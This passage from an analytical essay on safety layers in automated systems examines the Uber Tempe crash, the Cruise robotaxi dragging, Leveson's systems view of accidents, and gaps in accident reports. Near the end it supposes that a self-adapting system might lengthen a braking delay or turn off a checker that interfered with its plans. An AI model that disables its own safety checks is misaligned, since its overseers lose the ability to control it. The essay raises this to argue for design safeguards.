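Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could react to pedestrians.

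The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to guard against operators relying too much on the automation. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The operator had driven this route 73 times in automated mode, and after so many uneventful trips a person's attention is likely to drift.

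After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's warning and braking systems available during automated driving. Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

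In a proof about the software's decisions, a rule against knowingly driving into someone would have held until 1.2 seconds before impact, because until then the software calculated that the road ahead was clear or that the car could steer around the obstacle. After that, it predicted a collision but still delayed braking, which a model checker would have identified as a violation of the rule. The model checker would have found no violation if engineers had used Uber's own specification, which included the delay.

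### The Cruise robotaxi: a fallback that was unsafe in context

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over while she was still underneath, carrying out a fallback manoeuvre that moves a car out of traffic after a collision.

Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). The car classified the collision as a side impact (Fortune, 2024), so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her, but she survived.

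The design apparently included the right response, staying still, but the car selected the other one because its information about the collision was wrong. A proof that the car always selected the response specified for the type of collision it detected would probably still have been valid.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision.

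Pulling over after a collision is often sensible because a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash, but it is only safe if nobody is under or against the car. Suppose that staying in the lane leads to a second serious crash after 1 in 500 collisions, and that moving with someone underneath always causes serious injury. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 500. The car's sensors may be damaged or blocked after the collision, so they will rarely provide enough evidence that the chance is that low.

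The robotaxi had detected a person before it stopped. An additional, separate checker could have applied a simpler rule that kept the car stationary after a collision until it had located everyone it was tracking or a remote operator had confirmed that the area was clear. This checker would not need to identify the type of collision. A sensor under the car would also help, since the main sensors on most cars cannot detect anything there.

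Like a Simplex monitor, the Cruise car had to assess its situation correctly before switching to a fallback. It misinterpreted the collision, which both made a fallback necessary and led the car to choose the wrong one.

### Leveson's view of accidents

Nancy Leveson, who tested N-version programming with John Knight, has long argued that engineers confuse safety with reliability. She told MIT News that accidents increasingly come from unsafe interactions among components that have not failed and that meet their requirements. In her view, making each component more reliable does little to prevent such accidents. Older electromechanical systems were simple enough that engineers could test them exhaustively and remove design errors before use, which left component failures as the main cause of accidents. Engineers can no longer do this for systems with large amounts of software.

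In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson proposes an alternative based on systems theory, which she develops at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a control problem. Engineers identify the constraints that the whole system must obey, such as "the car must not move while a person is underneath", and then ask how each controller could fail to enforce them. The controllers include managers and regulators as well as software and operators.

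Thomas (2016) illustrates the idea with battery fires on the Boeing 787. Software shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, so the aircraft could not direct smoke out of the cabin. The software satisfied all its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

The Tempe crash fits this view best. Uber's system reported no sensor or software failures. Uber had built in a delay before the software braked, assuming that the operator was watching, but the operator came to rely on the software. Uber had also turned off Volvo's automatic braking system to prevent interference. Together, these factors left neither the operator nor any automated system ready to brake.

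The aircraft cases fit the pattern less well because a sensor or measuring unit did fail in each. But the faulty unit on flight 72 met its reliability requirements. Units of that type had produced this fault only three times in 128 million hours of operation. Both the rare fault and the gap in the filter were necessary for the accident.

One could argue that ordinary engineering would have prevented all four accidents without a new theory. A second sensor would have exposed the false reading on the MAX. Volvo's system used its own sensors and would probably have reduced the harm in Tempe. The ATSB lists several simple checks that would have prevented or weakened the A330's pitch-down, and a requirement to account for every pedestrian might have stopped the robotaxi from moving.

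This reply is strong on independent inputs but weaker on requirements. The ATSB considered whether incomplete requirements explained the A330's design error and decided that they explained little. A general requirement to withstand any fault in one unit would not necessarily have led to more tests, because Airbus already believed that the design met it. A requirement to withstand repeated false values would have worked, but engineers would realistically have written it only if they already knew about the problem.

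Independent layers also create new interactions. Volvo's system and Uber's software could send conflicting commands to the brakes, partly because the two were independent. Before adding such a layer, engineers have to decide which command takes priority and test the two systems together. Leveson recommends this kind of analysis, which helps engineers find where an independent check is needed and what it might disrupt.

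### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study failures, so their reports contain little about the harm a layer prevented. The filter on flight 72 removed almost all the false angles it received. The unit that sent them had also produced false values for half an hour on a flight in 2006, without affecting the aircraft's path. The ATSB looked closely at that flight only because of the later accident. Nobody knows how many stalls the A330's protections have prevented, so the report cannot show whether the protections do more good than harm, although one harmful activation in 28 million hours suggests that they do.

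The evidence can also depend on the company involved. The law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct had both Cruise and GM as clients, and Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), an independent analysis of the crash, had to rely mainly on that report and a redacted version of Exponent's.

None of these systems modified itself in service. Engineers had chosen the filter, the single sensor, the one-second delay and the pull-over rule before the vehicles set out. The accidents therefore show how fixed layers fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often an adaptive system would introduce such faults. An adaptation loop could plausibly reproduce some of these faults. One designed to reduce needless braking, for instance, might lengthen a delay like Uber's or turn off a checker that interfered with its plans, unless engineers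 had prevented it from changing either.

Adaptation would also make accidents harder to investigate. The ATSB took more than three years to complete its report on flight 72, even though the software had not changed and Airbus could reproduce the pitch-downs in simulation. If a robot retrains every night, the version that caused an accident may be gone by the next morning. Investigators would need a saved copy of that version, the data it received, and a record of every change the checking layer had approved.
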